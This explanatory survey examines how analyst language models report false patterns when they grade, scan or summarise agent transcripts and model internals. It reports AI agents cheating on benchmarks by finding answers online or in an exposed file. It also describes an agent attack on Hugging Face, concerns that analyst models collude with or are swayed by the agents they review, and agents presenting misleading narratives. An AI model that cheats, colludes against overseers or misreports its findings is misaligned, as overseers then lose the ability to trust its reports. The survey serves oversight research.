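# False patterns in language-model analysis of AI transcripts and model internals

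## How language models are used to analyse other models

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a large body of existing text. Many language models now work as agents, which receive a task, call tools such as a web browser or a command line, read the results and continue without a person directing each step. Researchers increasingly use a second language model, called an analyst model, to find out what an agent did and why it failed or succeeded. The analyst model reads, grades, searches, summarises or explains the outputs or inner workings of the model being studied, called the target model. Analyst models are fast and fluent, but some of what they report is wrong. A false pattern is a regularity, cause or difference that an analyst model reports but the data do not support.

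### What a transcript contains, and why people cannot read them all

Most of this analysis starts from transcripts, or logs, each of which records one model run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a typical layout. A system message gives the agent its role and a user message sets the task. The model then produces a message with up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The tool's output follows, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Logs usually also include metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes.

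Researchers read transcripts to find information that scores leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a pass rate gives the share of attempts that succeeded but not why the others failed. An agent that refuses the task, hits a software bug or mishandles a tool can get the same score of zero as one that lacks the skill.

Evaluations produce so much text that people struggle to read it all. The Institute's case study produced 6,390 transcripts, from nine models making ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, and many were longer than 10,000 words. Newer evaluations are far larger. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) puts current runs at 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, where a token is a word or part of one. Reading 100 million tokens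 would take about 5,000 hours, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

Reading a sample of transcripts is much less useful for finding rare behaviour than common behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own records for agents that had solved Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, by looking up the answers online. It found three instances for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model. A person spot-checking a few dozen transcripts would probably have missed all four. Limited time is another reason to use language models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied on AI agents that they considered often unreliable, because they could not have covered the material in time without them.

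### Four jobs

In the simplest use, a language model acts as a grader and assigns a score, a label or a preference. It might rate the harmfulness of a conversation from 0 to 5, or pick the better of two transcripts. Graders can also directly affect published results. For example, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators add a model judge that checks each run for broken rules and marks any run that breaks them as a failure.

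Scanning means looking for one defined behaviour across many transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of security exercises. A first reading suggested that some were refusing to take part. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals worded differently. The researchers therefore wrote a scanner that uses a language model to sort each transcript into one of four classes, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

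Inspect Scout is an open-source tool developed by Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. The user writes a question, and the tool has a model answer it for each transcript, processing thousands in parallel. It collects the answers in a table with references to the relevant messages. The sample yes-or-no question in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation is whether a faulty environment kept the agent from finishing its task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners that look for signs that a model knows it is being tested, or for calls to tools that do not exist.

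In open-ended summary or search, the researcher asks the analyst model what is going on without naming the behaviour in advance. The best-known tool for this is Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, which summarises, clusters and searches agent transcripts. Transluce says more than 25 organisations use it, including several leading AI companies. One sample request in Transluce's documentation is for the main reasons why GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model, does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, and it doesn't specify what kind of reason to look for.

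The last job is to describe in words what happens inside a network. A language model computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A neuron is, roughly, one position in such a list. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many. A language model, called the explainer, then describes what a neuron, feature or activation represents. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this idea to every neuron in GPT-2, with GPT-4 as the explainer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses a small version of the method. For each feature, the researchers collect the 15 responses that activate it most, ask GPT-5 what they have in common, and use its answer as the feature's label.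 Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (May 2026) instead trains Claude to put its own activations into words without collected examples, and a second copy tests the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. More often, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers score a description by whether another model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

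### Four kinds of error

Analyst models go wrong in several ways, and the differences matter because a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

Some errors are random, so a scanner run twice on the same transcript may flag it only once. Combining several verdicts reduces these errors because they occur in both directions. When CAISI searches transcripts for cheating, three reviewer models each give a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports only the detections that average 5 or more (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

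Systematic bias pushes verdicts in one direction, and combining verdicts from several models does little to correct it if they share the bias. Dubois and colleagues note that graders can prefer longer outputs and sometimes favour their own or those of similar models. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) gives an example from ordinary computer-security logs, which raise the same problem as AI transcripts. It examines 19 false alarms that were each raised by four or more models. In 18 of them, the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, such as a script called "invis.vbs". Four of the 19 were hard to label without outside context, so not all of the errors were clearly unreasonable. A majority vote would still have made them look better supported.

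Confabulation is fluent, specific content with no support in the material being analysed. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes flag a passage as present when it clearly is not. This error is serious but comparatively easy to catch, because a reader can ask for the message number and check the transcript.

Checking a cited message against the transcript does not expose the error when the observation is true but the inferred cause is false. CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because setting up the environment is part of the task. Mohl and colleagues found that scanners without this information misread the missing packages as a flaw in the benchmark, although every error message they could have cited was real. The UK Institute's case study describes behaviour that could be misread in a similar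 way. One model used the tool for submitting answers to refuse, calling it 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The number of calls could be mistaken for a sign of wild guessing, but about 30% of the model's transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of its own messages in them were variants of an apology for not complying.

The transcript often lacks the information needed to tell the right cause from the wrong one. CAISI's reviewer models flagged legitimate solutions as illegitimate until the evaluators gave them the intended solutions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in their survey of 90 studies, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. Even a longer log may not show what the benchmark's designers intended the agent to do.

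### Precision, recall and the base rate

For a defined behaviour, researchers can at least count the errors. Suppose the behaviour is cheating, and it occurs in 1% of their 10,000 transcripts (the base rate). Their scanner flags 95% of the transcripts with cheating (its recall) and 5% of those without it (its false positive rate).

| | Cheating | No cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
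| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 95 out of 590, or about 16%, even though the scanner judges 95% of all transcripts correctly. Honest transcripts outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many more false flags than true ones. Treating every flag as correct would put the cheating rate at 5.9% of runs, nearly six times the true rate.

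The same scanner is more precise when the behaviour is more common. Its precision rises to about 83% at a base rate of 20% and falls to about 2% at 0.1%. For half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the apparent rate, then dividing by recall minus the false positive rate. Here, (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5) gives 1%. However, a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the result. A researcher who believed it was 4% instead of 5% would get about 2%, double the true rate.

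Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two models both cheat in 1% of runs, but one has a writing style that triggers the scanner more often. If the false positive rate is 5% for its transcripts and 3% for the other model's, the apparent cheating rates are 5.9% and 3.9%. With thousands of transcripts from each model, that gap would pass an ordinary significance test even though the models cheat at the same rate.

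Some real scanners do better than the imagined one, and others do worse. The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Mohl and colleagues' scanner for tool failures did much worse. With GPT-5.4 as the analyst model, it had a recall of 74%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 score of 0.27, which implies that roughly one in six of its flags was correct. The estimate is imprecise because they had few confirmed cases. The difference between the two scanners is still plausible, because a refusal is usually easy to see in the text, while failed commands are common in any agent's work and only someone who knows the benchmark can tell which of them matter.

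### Why open-ended discovery carries more risk

Recall and false positive rates can't be calculated for an open-ended question such as "what went wrong in these runs?", because nobody has yet defined the problems the search is meant to find. Calculating recall requires a list of the real cases, and calculating the false positive rate requires cases known to be clean. For a refusal scanner, people can get both by labelling a few hundred transcripts, then compare those labels with the scanner's results.

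Comparing more features also raises the risk of a false finding. If two sets of runs do not really differ, and each of 20 unrelated features has a 5% chance of seeming to differ by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A researcher who chose a single feature beforehand would face a 5% risk. An analyst model that is free to choose which features to compare reports the ones that stand out, so a reader cannot tell how many others it checked.

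Open-ended tools also base one model judgement on another. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the usual setup in Docent. One model call reads each transcript and describes, for instance, any attempt to open a file that does not exist. A later call receives all the descriptions at once and clusters them "by root cause". For 100 transcripts, the model that names the causes therefore reads 100 descriptions and none of the transcripts themselves. If five of the descriptions contain an invented detail, nothing in its input reveals that. Asking for root causes or main reasons also puts some pressure on the model to find them, because the request presupposes that they exist.

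These are reasons to treat the results of open-ended search as hypotheses, and the toolmakers largely agree. Dubois and colleagues state that exploration alone cannot provide rigorous evidence. Transluce's Docent has an agent for surfacing new behaviours and a separate process for turning a vague notion such as "cheating" into a rubric that a judge can apply consistently. Exploration is still worthwhile, because a scanner finds only behaviours that someone has already thought to define.

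Some open-ended findings can be checked directly. In the Codex comparison, Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page attributes the newer model's 6.5-percentage-point deficit to time-outs, which ended 49% of its runs and 29% of the older model's. Time-outs can be counted without a language model, but the count does not show how many of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. In an earlier case, Docent had pointed to software packages missing from InterCode, another test of agents. When Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%.

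## Three positions on how far to trust a model's analysis

Transluce could confirm Docent's finding about missing packages by installing them and rerunning the test. Most findings can't be checked this directly, so researchers have to decide how far to trust an analysis they can only partly verify. They hold roughly three positions, which differ in what evidence they consider enough. Supporters of delegation want to be able to trace each claim to the passage behind it. Others treat the analyst model as a measuring instrument and want to know its error rate for the behaviour in question. Sceptics also want evidence that the method reports no pattern when none exists, and an analyst model that is independent of the target.

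### Delegation is worth its errors

The argument for delegating analysis to a model starts with the amount of data to read. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher might reasonably decide that finding a few broken tasks is not worth hours of reading. So without a model, the data would often not be analyzed at all.

Scores can also be badly wrong when nobody checks the logs behind them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that a scoring bug in one set of tests understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and that overly strict grading in CORE-Bench understated that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. In their own study of an airline customer-service test, errors and ambiguities in the tasks understated how often leading agents solve a task five times out of five by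 nearly 50%. Scores also don't show whether an agent that answered honestly first considered deceiving its evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues concede that log analysis "uses imperfect methods", but argue that it is still necessary.

Supporters also argue that people can catch many of the errors. In Docent, clicking a summary opens the matching part of the transcript. When Meng and colleagues asked whether an agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task, Docent returned 10 cases in which GPT-4o got stuck on a hacking exercise and began producing gibberish. Anyone who opened one could see the agent writing about "chestnut facts".

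Claims about causes need an experiment, which Docent can run by restarting an agent from a saved point with one thing changed. Docent found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one Cybench task by reading the answer in a file that the designers had exposed by accident. The agent failed in ten further tries after the answer was removed. In a transcript from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests, Claude refused to continue after an error message showed a file path containing "harmful_tools". It stopped refusing when the researchers shortened the path to "tools". These reruns are better evidence than a model's opinion, although a person still has to choose which findings to test.

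Meng and colleagues at Transluce write that "Docent summaries often contain false positives" and propose a benchmark to measure precision and recall. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents used for analysis may misread data or "cherry-pick examples and present a misleading narrative", and that the final output doesn't reveal such mistakes. Transluce's remedy is to make every step visible. The coding agent writes a plan that lists which transcripts a model will read and what it will look for, and a person can inspect the plan before it runs. In the demonstration, Claude Code planned a search for cheating in 200 successful runs of a software-engineering benchmark, and GPT-5.5 read the transcripts. The exercise took about 15 minutes.

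However, people may not check what they can. Two sample requests in Transluce's *Docent Agent* documentation tell the agent to accept its own plan automatically and go on to write the report. Conclusions drawn from summaries also cite the summaries, not the transcripts. Following citations exposes false alarms but not omissions, because no citation links to a passage the model overlooked.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, far more than they could have covered in that time without AI. But they found it difficult to spot-check the AI's analysis, because short passages made little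 sense without their context and the analyst models produced well over a thousand pages. They therefore "had to defer to" the analyst models "to a substantial extent". Their experience supports the argument that there is too much material to analyze without AI, and weakens the argument that people can catch the errors.

### An analyst model is a measuring instrument

Researchers who think in terms of measurement test a language model on each transcript-reading task by comparing its verdicts with known answers, rather than asking whether such models are reliable in general. They do this because a scanner that is excellent at finding refusals might be poor at finding sabotage. The fullest statement of this position is the guide by Dubois and colleagues, who come from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR, Princeton, RAND, Cambridge and Meridian Labs. CAISI says it contributed several practices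 from its own research on transcript review.

The guide also sets conditions on the human labels. Ideally, labellers should not know the scanner's verdict or the result the researcher expects, since either could bias their labels towards the error they are meant to catch. They should label some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, to find cases it missed, which checking its citations cannot reveal. Subjective qualities such as harmfulness need several labellers, because people disagree about them. A good result applies only to the version tested. If researchers change the model behind a scanner, "the entire scanner setup needs to be revalidated".

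In return, researchers get error rates, which delegation with citations does not provide. A reader who confirms 20 cited cases of cheating knows that at least 20 occurred, but not whether the total is 25 or 500.

How much validation is needed depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that delete a database. Such events are rare, so a person can check every flag, and the researcher should focus on missing as few events as possible. A safety evaluation may need only a handful of confirmed cases. Estimating how often agents cheat requires more validation, because false alarms and missed cases both change the estimate.

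This position is less useful for open-ended questions, and people investigating a new kind of incident may not have time to label cases. Even for defined behaviours, the advice rests on limited evidence. Dubois and colleagues write that "much of what we know comes from informal experiments and anecdotal experience". They list basic open questions, including how many labelled examples are enough, how quickly reliability falls as transcripts get longer, and how much a scanner's output varies between runs on the same logs. They found it hard to choose a sample size for their own refusal scanner and settled on labelling a quarter of the data.

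The labels are human judgements, so if the labellers share a mistaken idea of what cheating looks like, a scanner that reproduces it will score well.

### Agreement and good scores are not enough

Sceptics argue that a high score supports a finding only if a false finding would have scored lower. Researchers can check this with a null comparison, in which they apply the same method to data known to lack the pattern.

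Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to explanations of model internals in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with versions whose parameters were random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so it should score much lower on a measure of how well researchers have recovered learned features. In many settings the scores were similar. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores "do not, by themselves, guarantee" that an explanation has captured anything the network learned, and they want randomised baselines to become routine. The same reasoning applies to transcripts. If an analyst model lists the differences between two groups of runs, a researcher can shuffle the runs between the groups and ask again. If the second list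 is as long and as confidently worded as the first, the researcher has little reason to trust the first.

A model's analysis can match published human findings, and a model acting as judge can confirm the match, without the agreement coming from the experiment. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works out what individual components of a language model do. They compared its answers with published ones, and it seemed competitive with human researchers. But the model behind the agent had memorised at least one of the published answers and could guess others, and GPT-5, which judged whether the answers matched, had also memorised one. Some of the human explanations were incomplete or open to dispute.

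Sceptics also want the analyst model to be independent of the target. Their main example is the Hugging Face investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst, although the same model was behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They acknowledge that they were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive", and that reading about collusion might have made the analyst model more likely to collude. They noticed no lies, but are not confident that they would have. Critics objected that this method would fail in the case that matters most, where models really are working together against their overseers. Some asked why the investigators had not used models from another developer.

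An August 2026 forum post, *Hugging Face incident hypothesis*, argues that a transcript can itself sway the model reading it, which could happen without any loyalty between that model and the agent in the transcript. If the post is right, switching to a different developer's model for the analysis would solve only part of the problem. The evidence is thin, since the post relies on a remark by Wijk and colleagues that their analyst model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

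The sceptics' tests also have limits. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that even a random network performs simple computation, such as preserving structure already present in the text. An explanation of such a network can be accurate and still reveal nothing about learning, so similar scores for random and trained networks do not prove that the explanations of the trained network are false. A suitable null comparison may also be hard to find for a single incident, because there is no second version of the Hugging Face attack in which the agents did not cooperate. Passing the test doesn't prove a finding either, since an analyst model that correctly reports no difference in shuffled data can still name the wrong cause for a real difference.

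### Researchers who hold parts of several positions

These positions overlap a good deal in practice. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce co-wrote both *Introducing Docent* and the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, which calls for moving from open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?" to a more disciplined process. Magda Dubois, who was lead author on the log-analysis guide, also co-wrote that paper. Transluce's essay *Toward a public science of model behavior* adopts much of the case for measurement. It argues that automated judges should be a good proxy for human judgement and that outsiders should be able to challenge misleading evaluations.

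METR is connected to all three positions. Its staff delegated the Hugging Face analysis, one of its researchers is an author of the guide to validated scanners, and much of the sceptics' evidence comes from its report. Dubois and colleagues themselves recommend comparing refusal rates with a random baseline, which is close to what the sceptics ask for.

The sceptics aren't opposed to automation. Heap and colleagues call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient". Haklay and colleagues see their agent's ability to design its own experiments as a real advantage that earns no credit when only final answers are compared. They also propose a new automated test that does not depend on expert opinion. These researchers disagree mostly about how much checking a result needs before anyone relies on it, and what to do when there isn't time for all of it.

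### The questions on which they part

Experiments can address all five questions that separate the positions. The researchers have not published the predictions below in this form, but their arguments suggest them.

| Question | Supporters of delegation would expect | Supporters of measurement would expect | Sceptics would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models report patterns in noise? | Sometimes, but the cited passages will look weak to a person who reads them | Seldom for a well-defined behaviour, and at a rate that labelled clean cases reveal | Often, with genuine quotations that make the pattern look real |
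| Do checkers share errors? | Not enough to matter while people check the important claims | To an extent that varies by task and that human labels can measure | Heavily, especially among related models, so agreement overstates the evidence |
| Does the question shape the answer? | Yes, but a user can rephrase it and compare the results | Much less once a fixed rubric replaces an open question | Enough for an analyst model to confirm a false hypothesis |
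| Do scores track truth? | Well enough to decide what to read first | Yes, on data similar to the labelled sample | Not reliably, because a score can stay high when there is nothing to find |
| Do the controls suffice? | Yes, if people use the citations and rerun experiments | Yes for validated behaviours, no for open-ended discovery | Only with null comparisons and an independent analyst, and perhaps not against a deceptive one |

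The case for delegation depends most on how often analyst models mistake noise for a real difference. Spot-checking works if the cited passages support false patterns less well than true ones. But anyone who compares two large sets of runs can find real passages to illustrate a difference that does not exist, and a reader who checked each passage would find nothing wrong with it. If analyst models often do this, a reader would have to count how often the behaviour occurs in both sets, which is much more work than opening the cited passages.

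Measurement is weakest when results from the labelled sample are applied to new data. A scanner with an excellent score on last year's transcripts may fail on agents that write differently or have learned to hide what they do. Errors that models share are less of a threat here because people supply the labels, but the threat grows if those people start using language models to help them.

Sceptics would have to concede part of their case if simpler checks proved to catch nearly every false pattern. That would be so if analyst models usually reported no difference when given shuffled data, and if they judged related models as strictly as others. Null comparisons and independent analysts take time and money, and investigators with only six days might then do better to use both for reading more transcripts.

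## Whether models report patterns in data that has none

The most direct way to measure how often a language model reports false patterns is to give it data with no pattern to find. Researchers have done this with random numbers, shuffled DNA and correct computer code. Models reported false patterns almost every time in some tests and almost never in others, and the wording of the question explains much of the difference.

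### Random number series

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 724 series of whole numbers. "Idola tribus" is Francis Bacon's term for errors common to all people, including supposing that the world has more order than it does.

The series fell into eight categories. Three followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time, and three more followed such a rule except that one number was off by 1. Series in the seventh category rose by random steps, and those in the eighth consisted of random numbers from 1 to 99. Each model received five numbers and a request to "explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence". OpenAI's o3 graded every answer. An answer succeeded if it was consistent with the numbers or if it called a series random when the series had no clean rule.

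All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. The best of them on the random series, o3, gave a rule that contradicted the numbers for 48 of the 100 series, and Llama 3.3 did so for all 100. Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed the model to answer that the series was random.

| Results on 100 random series | Success, original prompt | Called random, original prompt | Success, "random" allowed | Called random, "random" allowed |
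|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

One of the random series, which the researchers used to try out the grader, was 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. GPT-4.1 answered that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. That rule fits the first three numbers, but it would make the fourth 40, not 25.

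The error in o4-mini's answer is harder to see at a glance. According to o4-mini, 33 and 51 are each three times a prime, 9 and 25 are squares of consecutive odd numbers, and the series alternates between the two kinds. The descriptions of the individual numbers are correct, but the series does not alternate, because the order after the initial 2 is multiple, square, square, multiple. A report on a transcript can similarly quote it accurately but give a false account of how the quotations are related.

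Gemini 2.5 Flash found a rule that does fit, in which the third, fourth and fifth numbers are 3², 5² and 7² + 2. Ishikawa and colleagues accepted this as correct, although it takes the first two numbers as given and makes an exception for the fifth. The success rates therefore include some rules fitted to noise. If "random" is the only answer counted as correct for a random series, success under the original prompt falls to between 0% and 28%.

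The original prompt tells the model that a regularity exists, which could lead it to report one where there is none. Results with the second prompt largely confirm this for four of the five models, whose success rates rose to between 83% and 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Average success on the three fully ordered categories stayed level or rose slightly, so allowing "random" as an answer did not stop the models from finding real rules. But with that option, o4-mini called 59% of the series in one of the nearly ordered categories random, and the scoring counted these answers as successes even though all but one of the numbers in each series followed a rule.

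The grader is a weaker part of the study. In a small trial on 21 answers that the researchers had labelled themselves, o3 chose the same verdict as they did, from four options, on 17. Only one of its mistakes concerned whether an answer was acceptable at all. However, o3 was also grading its own answers, and the grading prompt disclosed how each series had been generated, which may have made o3 more likely to reject rules proposed for random series. These problems could move the rates by some percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's change from 0% to 86%, because the same grader marked both sets of answers.

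When o3 graded its own 100 answers on random series, it rejected 48. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that it put forward patterns it recognised as wrong. However, o3 rejected them later, in response to a separate request to check the rule, so the result does not show that it had recognised the error when it wrote the answer. The result does suggest that a model can identify many of its own false patterns when asked only to check them.

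Once the models could answer "random", they did worse on nearly regular series than on random ones. o3 then succeeded on 94% of random series but 69% of geometric series with one altered number, and o4-mini on 97% and 46%. Under the original prompt, o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as a progression that always adds eight, although the last step adds seven. Agent transcripts are probably more like the nearly regular series, because a behaviour often appears in most runs of a group but not all. An analyst model might therefore report that the behaviour always occurs in that group.

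### Ambiguous evidence and newer models

The five models in the number test date from spring 2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer models uses different tasks. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task.

In one task, a person or model reads 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another, then picks a teammate from one of them. For each community, nine in thirteen statements describe good behaviour. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, GPT-5 13% and GPT-5.2 12%. Mai and colleagues interpret this as a false association between the larger community and good behaviour.

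This result is weaker evidence of false patterns than it looks. A larger sample gives more assurance that a group is well behaved, so a careful reader who must choose has a slight reason to pick the larger community. If every such reader did so, the smaller community would never be chosen, even though no one had seen a false pattern. In a control where the smaller community had a slightly better record, GPT-5.2 still chose it only 31% of the time, which is harder to defend. But on a similar task about companies, GPT-5.2 chose the smaller one 43% of the time, close to an even split.

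Another of their tasks, more relevant to transcript analysis, describes two ambiguous situations, one about a surge of emails and a promotion decision, the other about business owners' visits and price increases. People and models rated how strongly the events were connected from 1 to 7, where 4 means uncertain. People averaged 4.3, GPT-5 5.5 and GPT-5.2 6.2. GPT-5.2's rating rose only to 7.0 when the researchers added direct evidence of a connection, and fell to 2.6 when they reordered the events to make a connection less likely. So GPT-5.2 can tell strong evidence from weak, but it rated a suggestive coincidence nearly as high as direct evidence.

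Mai and colleagues discarded answers that did not commit to a choice or a number. This may overstate the tendency, because refusing to choose is arguably the best answer to some of these questions. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating for the ambiguous events, but it stayed 11% above the human average. GPT-5.2 rated these events as more connected than GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o did, so the results give no evidence that the problem has gone away in newer models. They also don't show how GPT-5.2 or any later model would do on random numbers.

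### Reading more into a text than it contains

When language models analyze ordinary text, they usually err by claiming more than the passage supports. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) had models label biomedical passages with concepts from a standard vocabulary, and examined 104 labels, from 20 passages, that the human annotators had not given. Eighteen were correct labels that the annotators had missed. In 59 of the other 86, the model had stretched a partial cue or an outcome into a broader claim about a biological process. A model making the same error with a transcript would report that the agent went looking for the answers when the transcript showed only that it listed a folder containing them.

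Four further stages of model review and filtering helped only partly, raising the share of labels that matched the human ones from 6% to 20% on a new, specialised vocabulary. A similar process reached 71% on a vocabulary of physical abnormalities. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' unfamiliarity with the specialised concepts. They used GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which are small and dated, and the task invited inference by asking for concepts that a passage only implies. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the kind of error than to how often it occurs now.

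DNA allows a stricter test, because researchers can destroy a sequence's meaning while keeping its general appearance. For *GenomeQA*, Long, Hou and colleagues (2026) shuffled sequences while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. They asked models whether a sequence contained real splice sites, the points where a cell cuts and rejoins a genetic message. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50% on these yes-or-no questions, no better than guessing, and the best of six models scored 54%.

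In one case Gemini 3 Pro described the supposed signals in a shuffled sequence and concluded that it was "a real genomic sequence rather than a shuffled control", although the prompt had warned that some sequences might be shuffled. Long and colleagues sorted 200 of the model's errors across all their tasks. Of these, 8% were of this kind, and in another 13% the model cited stretches of DNA that were not in the input. The 8% is a share of errors, so it does not measure how often the model mistakes a shuffled sequence for a real one.

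The prompt probably made false reports of patterns more likely. With an earlier version, models often declined to answer for lack of evidence, so the researchers rewrote it to forbid hedging and require the most likely option. The model could still have answered "no" to the shuffled sequence, but it was not allowed to say it couldn't tell.

Models can do better when they search for exact content. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested whether models could find a quotation in a transcript of the US Congress and return its time stamps. When the quotation was absent, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it 95% to 100% of the time. In a lighter check across six models, the three GPT-5 models never reported a false match. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had given false rules for 69 of the 100 random number series, so a model that often invents patterns in one task can rarely do so in another. A search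 for a quotation has a definite target, and "not there" is an ordinary answer. The same is largely true of a scanner for one precisely defined event, though its precision still depends on how common the event is.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

Several benchmarks now test whether a model can name the step that caused an agent to fail. The failures in these tests are real, so a false pattern here means blaming the wrong step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

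The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it found the right step in about 13% of the failures from automatically generated systems, compared with 19% for guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, approaching zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better.

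Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they judged which error was decisive without rerunning the system to see what would have happened without that error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations and that labelling a single step is too rigid.

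Later benchmarks avoid much of this dispute because their designers create the failures. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, and *ReCast* (2026) describes how the designers made each one by inserting a single error into a successful run. They kept only the errors that changed the outcome, so the cause is known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested models on 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 named the step with the inserted error 58.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%.

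However, inserted errors can be artificially easy to spot. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step in isolation, and it found the error in all 311 runs. A model could therefore score well on this benchmark without comparing the faulty step with the rest of the run. Xu and Gao also trained models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so they probably hadn't relied on the same clue. On 55 naturally occurring failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time.

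*VERSE* (2026) tested an analyst model on 1,354 runs with one inserted fault each, and scored the type of fault and its location separately. The model's first choice was the right type of fault in 62% of runs, but it identified the exact step in only 37%, or 57% if a neighbouring step counts. A report can therefore describe a fault that did occur but place it at the wrong step.

One reason is that the cause and the visible failure can be far apart. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) points out that an early mistake, such as dividing up a task badly, may show only when later steps fail. In one set of multi-agent runs that *CoLFA* (2026) analyses, 65% of the decisive errors made at decision steps came from an agent other than the one that produced the final output. An analyst model that looks near the end of the log will find something wrong there, but it may be a consequence rather than the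 cause.

Totals can be more reliable than individual verdicts. In one of the systems Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, despite many mistakes on single runs. This may be enough to decide which component to repair first. However, totals would not help if the analyst model were consistently biased against one agent, and this result comes from a single system.

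### Asking for a fault in correct work

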